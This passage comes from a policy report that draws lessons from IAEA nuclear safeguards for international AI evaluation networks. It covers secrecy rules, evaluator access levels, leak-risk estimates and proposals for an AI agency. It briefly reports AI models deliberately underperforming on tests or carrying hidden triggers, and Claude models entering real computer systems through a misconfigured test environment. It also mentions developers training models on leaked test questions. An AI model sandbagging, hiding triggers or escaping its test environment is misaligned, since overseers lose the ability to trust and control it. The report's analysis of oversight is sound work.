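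Both arrangements took more effort than the organisations wanted and caused unnecessary duplication, according to an IAEA article co-written by Chitumbo, a section head there. Fuel fabrication plants alone took up 60% of the inspection effort. A joint review in 1991 found that the IAEA was doing far more inspection in the Community than elsewhere for comparable work, according to *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA*.

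On 28 April 1992 the two organisations signed the New Partnership Approach, which replaced both arrangements. They agreed to plan inspections together and use the same procedures and instruments. Under a principle called "one job, one person", a single inspector does a task that previously required people from both organisations. Both can use the resulting data, but the IAEA still makes enough checks of its own to reach an independent conclusion. In November 1993 a British minister told Parliament that there had been considerable progress but that negotiations were still going on (Hansard, 1993).

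Both organisations described the duplication in similar terms, so there is little doubt it was real. It is harder to know how much checking they could safely give up. If both use the same faulty detector, they will make the same mistake, so the IAEA has to be able to test shared equipment itself.

The EU's AI Office and a central AI body could divide their work similarly. The Office would run a cyber test once, and the central body would receive the raw logs and repeat a few attempts. But the EU's confidentiality rules might prevent the Office from sharing the logs, and the developer would have to accept a second tester.

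### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were nuclear rivals until the 1980s, and for years both refused to join the NPT. *Regional Arrangements Nuclear Weapon Free Zones and ABACC* (2004) explains that their 1991 agreement to inspect each other created a common accounting system and a joint agency, ABACC, to run it. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC brought in the IAEA through a four-party agreement.

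Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA accepted the four-party agreement as meeting their NPT obligations. Both countries kept their national authorities, as Marzo (2021) stresses. A Brazilian plant therefore answers to Brazil's own regulator, to ABACC and to the IAEA.

According to NTI's summary of the agreement, the IAEA and ABACC coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplication, but each draws its own conclusions. The IAEA takes account of how well the common system works but still makes independent measurements.

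Argentina and Brazil have disagreed with the IAEA about how much weight to give ABACC's work. As of 2012, neither country had signed an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to information and places. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil argued that mutual inspection already provided a higher level of assurance. This argument has some merit, since a neighbour that fears a secret bomb has a strong reason to inspect carefully. But two neighbours can also share an interest in keeping outsiders away from certain technology. In 2004 Brazil kept IAEA inspectors from seeing its uranium centrifuges, saying it had to protect trade secrets, and the two sides had to work out a way to check the plant without a full view of the machines.

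AI institutes could inspect each other in pairs without waiting for a worldwide body. South Korea and Singapore already run joint tests. Each could also re-run a sample of the other's national tests, though both would need trained testers. A central body could later check the pair's work, as the IAEA checks ABACC's.

### Judging each state as a whole

Until the 1990s the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that governments had declared. Iraq had a secret weapons programme despite its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's account of strengthened safeguards, the discovery of this programme showed that inspectors also had to look for what governments had not declared. The IAEA approved a model additional protocol in May 1997 and began to assess each state as a whole. Its staff decide where to inspect by considering the state's plants and technical skills together with satellite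 images, publications and information from other governments.

A state with no sign of hidden activity can then have fewer routine inspections. This arrangement, which combines the older checks with the additional protocol, is called integrated safeguards, and it covered 69 countries by the end of 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

Russia led objections to this approach from about 2012. Critics feared that the IAEA would treat two countries with similar plants differently, especially because it takes into account how well a state cooperates. They also worried that hostile governments could supply false intelligence. The IAEA replied in reports to its board in 2013 and 2014 that it pursues the same objectives in all states with the same type of agreement, judges them on objective factors, and gains no new legal powers from the approach.

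Figures in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2025) show how unequal inspection effort can be across countries. In 2024, 32 countries had safeguards agreements but no additional protocol in force. Iran had 21 of their 100 nuclear facilities but accounted for 493 of the 682 inspections and 1,260 of the 1,895 days that inspectors worked.

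Iran cited these figures as proof of its cooperation. They are weak evidence of discrimination, because Iran was the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA aims to check every month. The same standard can require very different amounts of inspection. If ten items are false and the accepted chance of missing all of them is 5%, the sampling formula gives 26 checks in a store of 100 items and only six in a store of 20.

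The complaint about intelligence is more serious. Iran says the IAEA's findings about old undeclared sites come entirely from Israel, its enemy. But in the same document, Iran says it could not explain nuclear particles found at those sites and suspects sabotage. The IAEA therefore had physical samples as well as Israeli documents. An AI body that received a tip about a rival country's model would similarly need to confirm it with its own test.

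It could limit accusations of bias by publishing its sampling rule in advance. But if it also re-ran more tests from institutes with a poor record, somebody would have to decide what counted as a poor record, which would reopen the argument over cooperation.

### Rules on secrecy and known breaches

Inspectors learn where a country keeps dangerous material and how its plants work. The model agreement therefore forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person. The exceptions are the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit, and staff who need the information for their work. The IAEA can publish a summary of the material under safeguards only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The additional protocol also obliges the IAEA to have strict rules for handling secrets, employment terms that protect them,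 and procedures for breaches.

Code numbers on dust samples keep laboratory staff from knowing which country a sample came from. This protects the country and makes it harder for an analyst to favour or harm it, though an unusual mixture of isotopes might still reveal the origin. An AI body could remove the names of the institute and the model from logs before sending them to outside graders, but a log containing instructions for breaking into a network would still be dangerous.

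These precautions have not always worked. In November 2012 hackers published contact details of experts who had worked with the IAEA, taken from an old server. A more damaging case became public in 2025, when the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and studied its confidential documents. The documents included questions inspectors planned to ask on coming visits, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that the incident was several years old and that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called such actions incompatible with the spirit of cooperation. Iran's mission called the accusation slander and demanded the IAEA withdraw it.

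An AI developer that obtained an institute's test questions in advance would have a similar advantage, because it could train the model to answer only those questions safely.

A smaller incident shows how inspectors can break the rules by accident. After inspecting Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took pages describing its interior to Vienna instead of leaving them at the IAEA's office in the plant. The IAEA returned the pages 12 days later and expressed regret. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) says the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that confidentiality was not breached. Iran considered their removal a breach of the safeguards agreement and barred both inspectors. The IAEA was judging its own conduct, and Iran had reason to be sensitive, since the United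 States bombed Fordow in June.

The IAEA's reports to governments leak regularly. On 13 November 2026 it circulated a confidential report on Iran, and journalists had read it the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Two days later Iran's foreign ministry complained that Western pressure had led to repeated leaks of this kind, according to a Russian state media report, Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The Board had made three earlier reports on Iran public within six to eight days, so these leaks do limited harm, but leaks of inspectors' notes or exact measurements would be much worse.

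### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency until its Supreme National Security Council judged that certain conditions had been met.

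Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on steps to resume inspections. By Iran's count, inspectors made 11 visits between the end of August and 11 November, none of them to the bombed sites. Iran also refused some planned visits to undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA's November report. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. The public could not judge whether either side had broken it, because the text was secret. Grossi had told the Board that it was a document for carrying out safeguards and therefore not public (IAEA, 2025).

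The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, as far as is known, the IAEA has inspected only the Bushehr power station, in June and September. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, remains or where it is. Before the first attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of this uranium, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms itself. Satellite images showed vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but could not show whether the vehicles were moving it.

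Iran argues that it has not suspended its obligations but cannot carry them out. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, cited two rules of treaty law, one for duties that have become impossible to perform and one for a fundamental change of circumstances. He also pointed out that the IAEA had itself stopped inspections because of the danger. In November he said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state outlet Press TV.

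The IAEA replies that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

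Iran's argument is strongest for damaged sites during the fighting. It is weaker for the undamaged sites that Iran kept closed in autumn 2025, and weaker still for the written report on its uranium that the IAEA has requested since that summer. Iran may fear that its enemies would use such a report to choose bombing targets, but this concern about confidentiality does not make the report impossible to write.

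Iranian officials have repeatedly accused Grossi of revealing secrets. In 2025 they said their intelligence agencies had documents proving he gave Israel details of nuclear sites and the names of scientists, according to Fair Observer. If the documents are genuine IAEA files, they support the IAEA's complaint that Iran had been collecting such files. Iran's mission in Vienna also protested that Grossi had spoken publicly about where Iran keeps its nuclear material (IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*). In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said Grossi was passing information to the country's enemies (Anadolu Ajansı's *İran*).

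France, Germany and the UK condemned threats against Grossi in June 2025 (French Foreign Ministry, 2025, *Iran*). A year later the IAEA's Board called his work and the IAEA's "professional, independent and impartial". These statements show political support, but they are not evidence of what he passed on.

The United States has offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran wrote to the IAEA to express concern and stress confidentiality, the Associated Press reports. The offer gives anyone who knows Iran's sites, including former inspectors, a reason to break the secrecy rules. AI testers might face similar temptations, since a rival company or an intelligence service would pay well for the logs of a successful attack.

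### Differences between plutonium and AI models

The IAEA is a difficult model for an AI agency to follow because nuclear material is physical. Inspectors can weigh and count it, and a theft of 8 kilograms leaves 8 kilograms less in the stockpile. Copying a model's parameters leaves the original unchanged, so even a perfect inventory would not reveal the theft. An AI agency could still count the specialised chips on which large models run, but it would learn little from this about what a particular model can do.

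The IAEA also knows how much material it is looking for. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount does not change from month to month. No similar figure exists for a model's skill at breaking into networks, and better tools can make an old model more dangerous without changing its parameters.

IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear plants because governments have signed binding agreements, while most AI institutes depend on developers' consent. Anthropic broke no publicly known agreement when it kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. Iran was obliged to admit inspectors, so when it kept them out, the IAEA could cite the obligation, report the refusal to its Board and state what it could no longer verify. The agreement still did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites.

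The NPT places the weakest inspection duties on the five countries it allows to have nuclear weapons, which include the United States, China and the UK. The IAEA inspects only the civil facilities these countries have offered for inspection, and does not inspect their weapons programmes. The United States and China are also home to the developers of the most capable AI models. An AI treaty on the same terms would let inspectors into laboratories in Kenya and Canada, but into OpenAI's and Anthropic's only if the US government agreed.

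## Rules for what to share with whom

The IAEA has binding rules on who may see its inspectors' findings, whereas each member of the Network decides for itself what to share. Two proposals offer some guidance. One covers what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by telling the other members more. The other, from Canada's institute, is based on what readers need in order to understand a test.

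### Thurnherr's three categories

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the institutes share useful information with the Network by default, unless it contains a developer's trade secrets or could, if leaked, help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. The institutes should keep such information from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

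| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; testing software; standards for testing and for managing risk; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; detailed test methods; forecasts of risks and capabilities; test results, once the model is released |
| Withhold from the Network | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; developers' proprietary information; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

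Sharing standards and software helps other institutes learn to test and spares developers from conflicting demands. Common standards also give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest ones. If institutes agree on what counts as an AI incident, governments will find it easier to set up international incident reporting later.

The middle category contains material that could help both testers and attackers. Detailed methods may show how to draw out a dangerous skill. A forecast that a model will be good at a particular crime could give criminals a reason to steal it. Developers worry less about results after release, but a very detailed report could still damage an institute's relations with them.

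Evaluation results shared before a model's release could help a commercial competitor or a rival state, and reports of cyber incidents could show thieves where a company's defences are weak. Thurnherr warns that if an institute without legal powers shared this information too widely, developers might stop telling it about their models. She gives no example, but developers have an obvious commercial reason to withhold information in that case. The argument is weaker for the EU's AI Office, which can demand information, and she expects her categories to need revision if other institutes gain similar powers.

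She judges each item by the interests of two institutes that she assumes have good access to developers. The other eight members might judge differently, because the withheld category includes the early warnings they cannot get themselves. The UK was briefly in their position when it lost access to new American models in September 2026. She also acknowledges that the categories are very broad. A mathematics score and a log of a successful cyberattack both count as test results.

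### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, makes openness the default for all evaluators. They should at least state the purpose of a test, the method, the model version and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. They should consider withholding data sets with dangerous content, techniques for getting past safeguards, and questions that publication would spoil. If they withhold a data set, they should still explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

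An evaluation institute should give the public enough detail to understand a result, but not enough to help anyone misuse the model. It can share more with trusted bodies such as governments, under suitable controls. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

The two proposals agree on software and standards but differ on how far to trust the Network. The Canadian AI Safety Institute lists the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive methods for getting past safeguards, while Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to give them detailed methods. Neither explains how to check that a member can keep information secret. The joint exercises did not test this, and a Network with tiers of membership would still need a way to check it before admitting anyone to the inner tier.

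They also differ about timing. Thurnherr's rule depends mainly on whether a model has been released, whereas the Canadian proposal has no separate rule for results from unreleased models. An institute could combine the two by following her rule until release and the Canadian one afterwards. In the Zero Energy test, for example, only OpenAI and the British government would know the score until the model's release. The institute would then publish the score, settings and number of attempts, give OpenAI the full logs, and let other members see parts of the logs under supervision. It would keep the range itself secret for use on the next model.

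### Three conflicts between openness and secrecy

A set of ordinary mathematics questions contains no trade secrets and is no use to an attacker, so it passes both of Thurnherr's tests. Publishing it can still spoil it for testing later models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore suggests withholding some questions and comparing a model's scores on the published and unpublished questions.

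Suppose an evaluator randomly splits 400 questions into two equal sets, publishes one and keeps the other secret. A later model answers 90% of the published questions correctly and 70% of the secret ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.9 points, so the 20-point gap is about five standard errors. The model has almost certainly trained on the published questions or on something close to them, and 70% is the better estimate of its ability.

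Keeping a small reserve of questions secret may not be enough, because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. Training on these would also spoil any secret questions that resemble them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share of each question set, but says they still disagree about how much.

Sharing results widely can also make developers less willing to cooperate. To reduce this risk, an institute and a developer could agree before testing starts on who will receive which results and when. But the Network cannot sign contracts for its members, so ten institutes that each negotiated with four developers would need 40 agreements. A shared template would save work and might stop a developer from imposing stricter terms on smaller institutes.

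The third conflict is between secrecy and independent checking. If the British institute's staff had missed the setup error in the Zero Energy test, no other country could have discovered it from the published score. Japan or France could build its own range to measure the same skill, but that might take months. The extra work would have some value because, as Thurnherr notes, institutes that share everything and never repeat each other's work may all end up relying on the same mistaken method.

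### From questions and answers to internal workings

How deeply an institute's staff can examine a model also affects what they can learn from it and what they could leak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) describes three levels of access.

At the first level, often called black-box access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. They may also see its written reasoning and receive a version with the safeguards off. The Zero Energy test needed only this level of access. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but showing that it lacks one is harder because they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. If their logs leak, readers may find working attacks in them. A rival with enough of the model's answers can also use them to train an imitation.

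With grey-box access, testers also see some of the numbers behind an answer, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. If a model would give a forbidden one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, testers who ask 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but they could read its probability after asking once. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, to bring out skills it normally refuses to show. However, the probabilities can reveal clues to the model's size and design, and a criminal could use the same training examples to remove another model's refusals.

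White-box access lets testers examine and change a model's internal activity while it runs. They may find that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test, or that a hidden phrase triggers harmful behaviour. In the worst case, they could reconstruct parts of the model. They would also see how the developer trained it and which prompts the developer used to test its safeguards. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box testing on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open-weight models. The European Commission has since gained the right to request such access.

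*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same levels and rates the risks of particular kinds of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. The table gives some of their ratings.

| What the evaluator can use | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
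|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | High | Low |
| Internal workings, to read | High | Medium | High |
| Internal workings, to change | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High |

They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could use it to plant a hidden fault. The last row matters more for the Network because its members are much more likely to exchange test results than a model's internals, and results can reveal both a model's weaknesses and its defences.

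The ratings are expert judgments, and some of the threats behind them are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. The ratings also leave out whether the safeguards are on, which matters for national institutes. A tester with simple question-and-answer access to a model without safeguards can ask it directly for an attack.

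Deeper access helps little without time and skilled staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days for the first two levels of access and longer for the third. In 2025 the British institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute of six people would probably learn more from a month of questions and answers than from a week with a model's internals.

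### Ways to protect what testers see

In remote testing, the model stays on the developer's machines and testers reach it through a controlled connection. They can examine some of its internal workings without receiving a copy, so a thief who breaks into the institute could steal any logs stored there but not the model. Remote testing also shows the institute's secret questions to the developer, unless the developer keeps no record of them. The European Commission can require developers not to keep these records, but most institutes can only request it.

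At a supervised site, visitors read sensitive material without taking copies away. For instance, British staff could let a French tester read the logs of a surprising result in a secure room. The tester could then judge whether the score came from the model or from the prompts, and France would not have to store logs that show how to break into networks. The host would have to vet and escort visitors, and it could not stop them from remembering what they read.

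An institute can also separate duties, so that one person holds the secret questions, another runs the model and a third keeps the logs. A dishonest employee, or a thief with one employee's password, then gets only part of the material. This is difficult for an institute with six staff, who have to cover for absent colleagues.

Institutes and developers can add simpler measures, such as accounts that expire when a test ends, records of who opened which file, and contracts that require evaluators to delete data and report breaches. Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for the technical controls and both sides responsible for most procedures and contracts. They also propose assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access. Nobody makes these assessments for the Network as a whole, so each developer or institute has to judge a partner's security for itself.

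A more ambitious option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code and releases only agreed results. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". She argues that new auditing rules require security but give little guidance on how to achieve it. An enclave might let one institute run secret questions on a model without the developer seeing them. But Charnock and colleagues point out that these tools need to become more efficient for large computations, and that everyone involved still has to be online at the same time.

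### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly for about two weeks. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's access with information from an earlier breach at another company.

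Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. The source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

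*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who estimated that thousands of people at the companies in Anthropic's limited release probably had access. He thought a leak was inevitable and that each company that joined made one more likely. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Lindner also said China must already have got into the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this break-in.

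The incident is good evidence that an outside evaluator can be a weak point even if the model never leaves the developer's control, since the outsiders could use the model remotely without having a copy. But the contractor was not a government institute, and one incident cannot show how common such incidents are. Still, this one suggests that a network should count the people with access as well as the organisations.

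### Ten institutes or one hub

Suppose each of ten institutes has a 2% chance of a leak in any year. This figure is invented, because nobody has published a real one. If leaks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one among n institutes is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance for each institute. For the ten institutes this is about 18%, compared with 2% for one hub with the same security.

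A single hub is clearly safer than ten institutes that each hold a complete copy of the material. The hub's yearly chance of a leak would have to exceed 18% before the ten institutes became the better choice. That chance might be lower than 2%, because the hub could afford specialists and live monitoring, or higher, because it would attract more determined thieves. The hub loses its advantage if it sends complete copies to the institutes, because there would then be eleven holders and a 20% chance of at least one leak a year.

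If each institute instead holds a different tenth of the material, the yearly chance of at least one leak is still 18%, but a single leak exposes only a tenth. Over many years, the ten institutes would lose as much on average as the hub, in frequent small leaks instead of rare complete ones. The hub is safer if any tenth contains a working attack that could do serious damage. If a thief needs parts from at least two institutes to do harm, the yearly chance of a harmful leak falls to 1.6%, slightly below the hub's 2%.

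These figures assume that failures are independent, but institutes may use the same software, contractors or cloud services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how one wrong setting in an outside company's test environment led to three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. A fault in a tool that all ten institutes used could expose them all at once.

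Suppose half of each institute's 2% annual risk of a leak comes from a shared fault of this kind. All ten then have a 1% chance of leaking together each year, and the chance of at least one leak falls from 18% to about 11%. If each institute holds a complete copy, the shared fault makes a complete loss less likely, because any single leak would expose everything. If each holds a tenth of the material, the shared fault removes much of the benefit of dividing it, because a complete loss would otherwise be almost impossible.

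| Arrangement | Yearly chance of at least one leak | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One hub holds everything | 2% | Everything |
| The hub also sends complete copies to ten institutes | 20% | Everything |
| Ten institutes hold complete copies | 18% | Everything |
| Each holds a different tenth | 18% | Usually a tenth |
| Each holds a different tenth, and half the risk is shared | 11% | Usually a tenth, but a 1% chance each year of losing everything |
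| Each stores a tenth but can open all of it | 18% | Possibly everything |

The last arrangement could easily arise by accident. Ten institutes might each keep their own logs, as a federated design requires, and then connect them through a search system that every member can use. A thief with one tester's password could then read the logs of all ten. Storing the logs separately protects them only if each institute must also approve requests to read its own, and that would slow down members with good reason to read them.

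## Proposals for a new central body and for a looser network

Before the Network first met in November 2024, three research organisations published plans for how it should work. By autumn 2026 governments were also discussing whether AI needed a new international institution.

### The plans of 2024

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted a secretariat to coordinate research, help standardise tests, manage admissions and find funding. In *Safer together* it compared three ways to set one up.

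A rotating secretariat would pass from member to member, like the presidency of the G7. No country could dominate for long, but each host might change the priorities, and every handover would disrupt long projects. A permanent office in one country would keep its staff and contacts, though other members might suspect it of serving the host. An international organisation such as the UN or the OECD could instead house the secretariat, bring in countries that have no institute, and charge members in proportion to their GDP. However, decisions would probably take longer, developers might find it harder to provide models, and the most advanced models would be only one of a large membership's many concerns.

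IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concentrated on membership and proposed three tiers:

- Core members would have an established institute, full voting rights and access to everything the Network shares. They would therefore need strong cybersecurity.
- Associate members, whose governments had only begun to work on AI safety, would join working groups and see selected material, but could not vote.
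- Observers, such as other governments, universities and companies, would advise on particular projects.

The secretariat would have permanent places for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating places for the other core members. A joint fund would help pay for the secretariat and for poorer members' work. IAPS also suggested admitting individual Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers, in case the United States and its allies refused to work with the Chinese government.

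Tiers would make secrets easier to protect but would disadvantage the weakest members. Kenya has no dedicated institute, so it would probably have become an associate without a vote, whereas it now has the same standing as the United States. There was also a risk that a member would keep its permanent place after it stopped running joint tests. The United States, which would have held one of these places, took part in neither of the joint exercises of 2025.

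CSIS first considered what members would get in return for their staff time and money. It wanted them to set goals with deliverables and timelines, choose mechanisms such as shared platforms or annual conferences, and explain how the Network differed from the many other international AI initiatives. It also argued for common methods on economic grounds, since governments using the same scale could require different scores without making developers take ten different tests. Only the ten members would do the testing and bear its costs, which would leave other countries out.

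### What the Network adopted

The members have not said which of these plans they followed, but some of their later decisions match them. They made testing methods their main shared work, as IAPS had recommended, and in July 2026 they finished a guidance document, the kind of product CSIS had asked for. Singapore led the language tests and the UK led the cyber tests, which was a small trial of The Future Society's idea that institutes should specialise.

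The UK's role as coordinator resembles a rotating secretariat, though nobody has announced that the role will rotate. The members have announced no tiers, joint fund, permanent staff or mutual recognition.

The Future Society had also warned institutes not to rely too heavily on partners for critical work, because a political dispute could end the cooperation. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to delay the British institute's access to new models, which supports that warning.

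### The call led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. The signatories ask three groups to act:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
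- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

The institution could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models cross certain capability levels. The signatories do not propose that it run tests, demand access to a model or stop a release. They also do not specify the levels, the budget or what the institution would verify.

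Verification could mean at least three things. To check national institutes' results, the institution would need the models and the test material. To check whether companies follow their own safety protocols, it would need their internal records. To check whether governments keep a promise, such as a pause in training, it might have to send inspectors into data centres. Governments would have to choose among these before they could estimate the cost or decide whom to hire.

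The official list of signatories at launch has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. News reports gave different totals. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries the day after launch, and an October article put the number above 30. The call was open to further signatures, so the later totals may be right for their dates.

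Half of the Network's members were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The other five members (France, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States) were missing, as were China and India. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement of his own during the UK's coming presidency of the G20.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (2026). The leaders and aides they interviewed saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that supports its economy.

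Seven weeks later the Paris Declaration attracted France, Japan and the UK but was less ambitious. It mentions the September call without repeating the idea of a new institution. The signatories would explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The text that Government.nl published on 10 November lists verification among the urgent priorities, unlike the version in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which was published a day earlier with only six governments' names.

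OpenAI and Anthropic also signed in Paris. They agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so the declaration gave no right of access to institutes that didn't already have access. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth.

### An agency like the IAEA

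Other proposals draw on the control of nuclear weapons. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that governments have managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once led the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the comparison with nuclear arms control offers "transferable lessons or false equivalence".

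An AI agency with the IAEA's powers would go well beyond the September call. Governments would have to report their institutes' results, and the agency would re-run a sample of the evaluations, keep the records and charge its members fees. This would need a treaty, which would achieve little without the United States and China.

Supporters can answer that the IAEA also began with modest powers. It opened in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty required most countries to accept full inspections. An AI institution could likewise start by setting standards and add inspectors later. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, whereas an AI treaty covering the most capable models would have to bind the United States and China themselves.

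### Komaitis's case for distributed expertise

The internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis agreed with the call's demands for testing but doubted that a new institution was the right next step. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), he argues that too few public bodies can test advanced models, so governments depend on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He would build expertise in many countries first and then connect it.

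His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body writes technical standards, regional registries allocate addresses, and ICANN coordinates domain names. Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was chaotic. A coordination centre followed, but it never became a world authority. Companies, universities and governments set up their own response teams, and in 1990 they formed a forum, FIRST, to exchange information.

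Komaitis wants national or regional centres to test AI models in the conditions in which people use them. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with language or public services that a tester in California would miss. Common standards would make results comparable, and the centres would share sensitive information through trusted channels. Accreditation would show that a centre had the skill and security to handle advanced models, and agreed procedures would give it controlled access to them.

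The comparison works well for incident reports. Each response team can see attacks on its own network that others cannot, just as Kenyan banks see frauds that a British tester does not. It works less well for access to models. Companies had to follow the internet's standards to exchange traffic with other networks, but OpenAI's models work just as well if the company refuses access to an institute in Nairobi. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet.

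His network would also need some central authority, because accreditation means little unless someone can refuse it. ICANN is itself a central body with a narrow task. He and the signatories of the call therefore disagree mainly about which powers to centralise and when.

### Preparing the Network for a crisis

In June 2026 Chatham House proposed strengthening the existing Network to deal with attacks that use AI. The proposal drew on two cyberattacks from 2017, one of which disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Chatham House argues that in such a crisis countries need technical authority, trusted information and private channels to other governments and companies.

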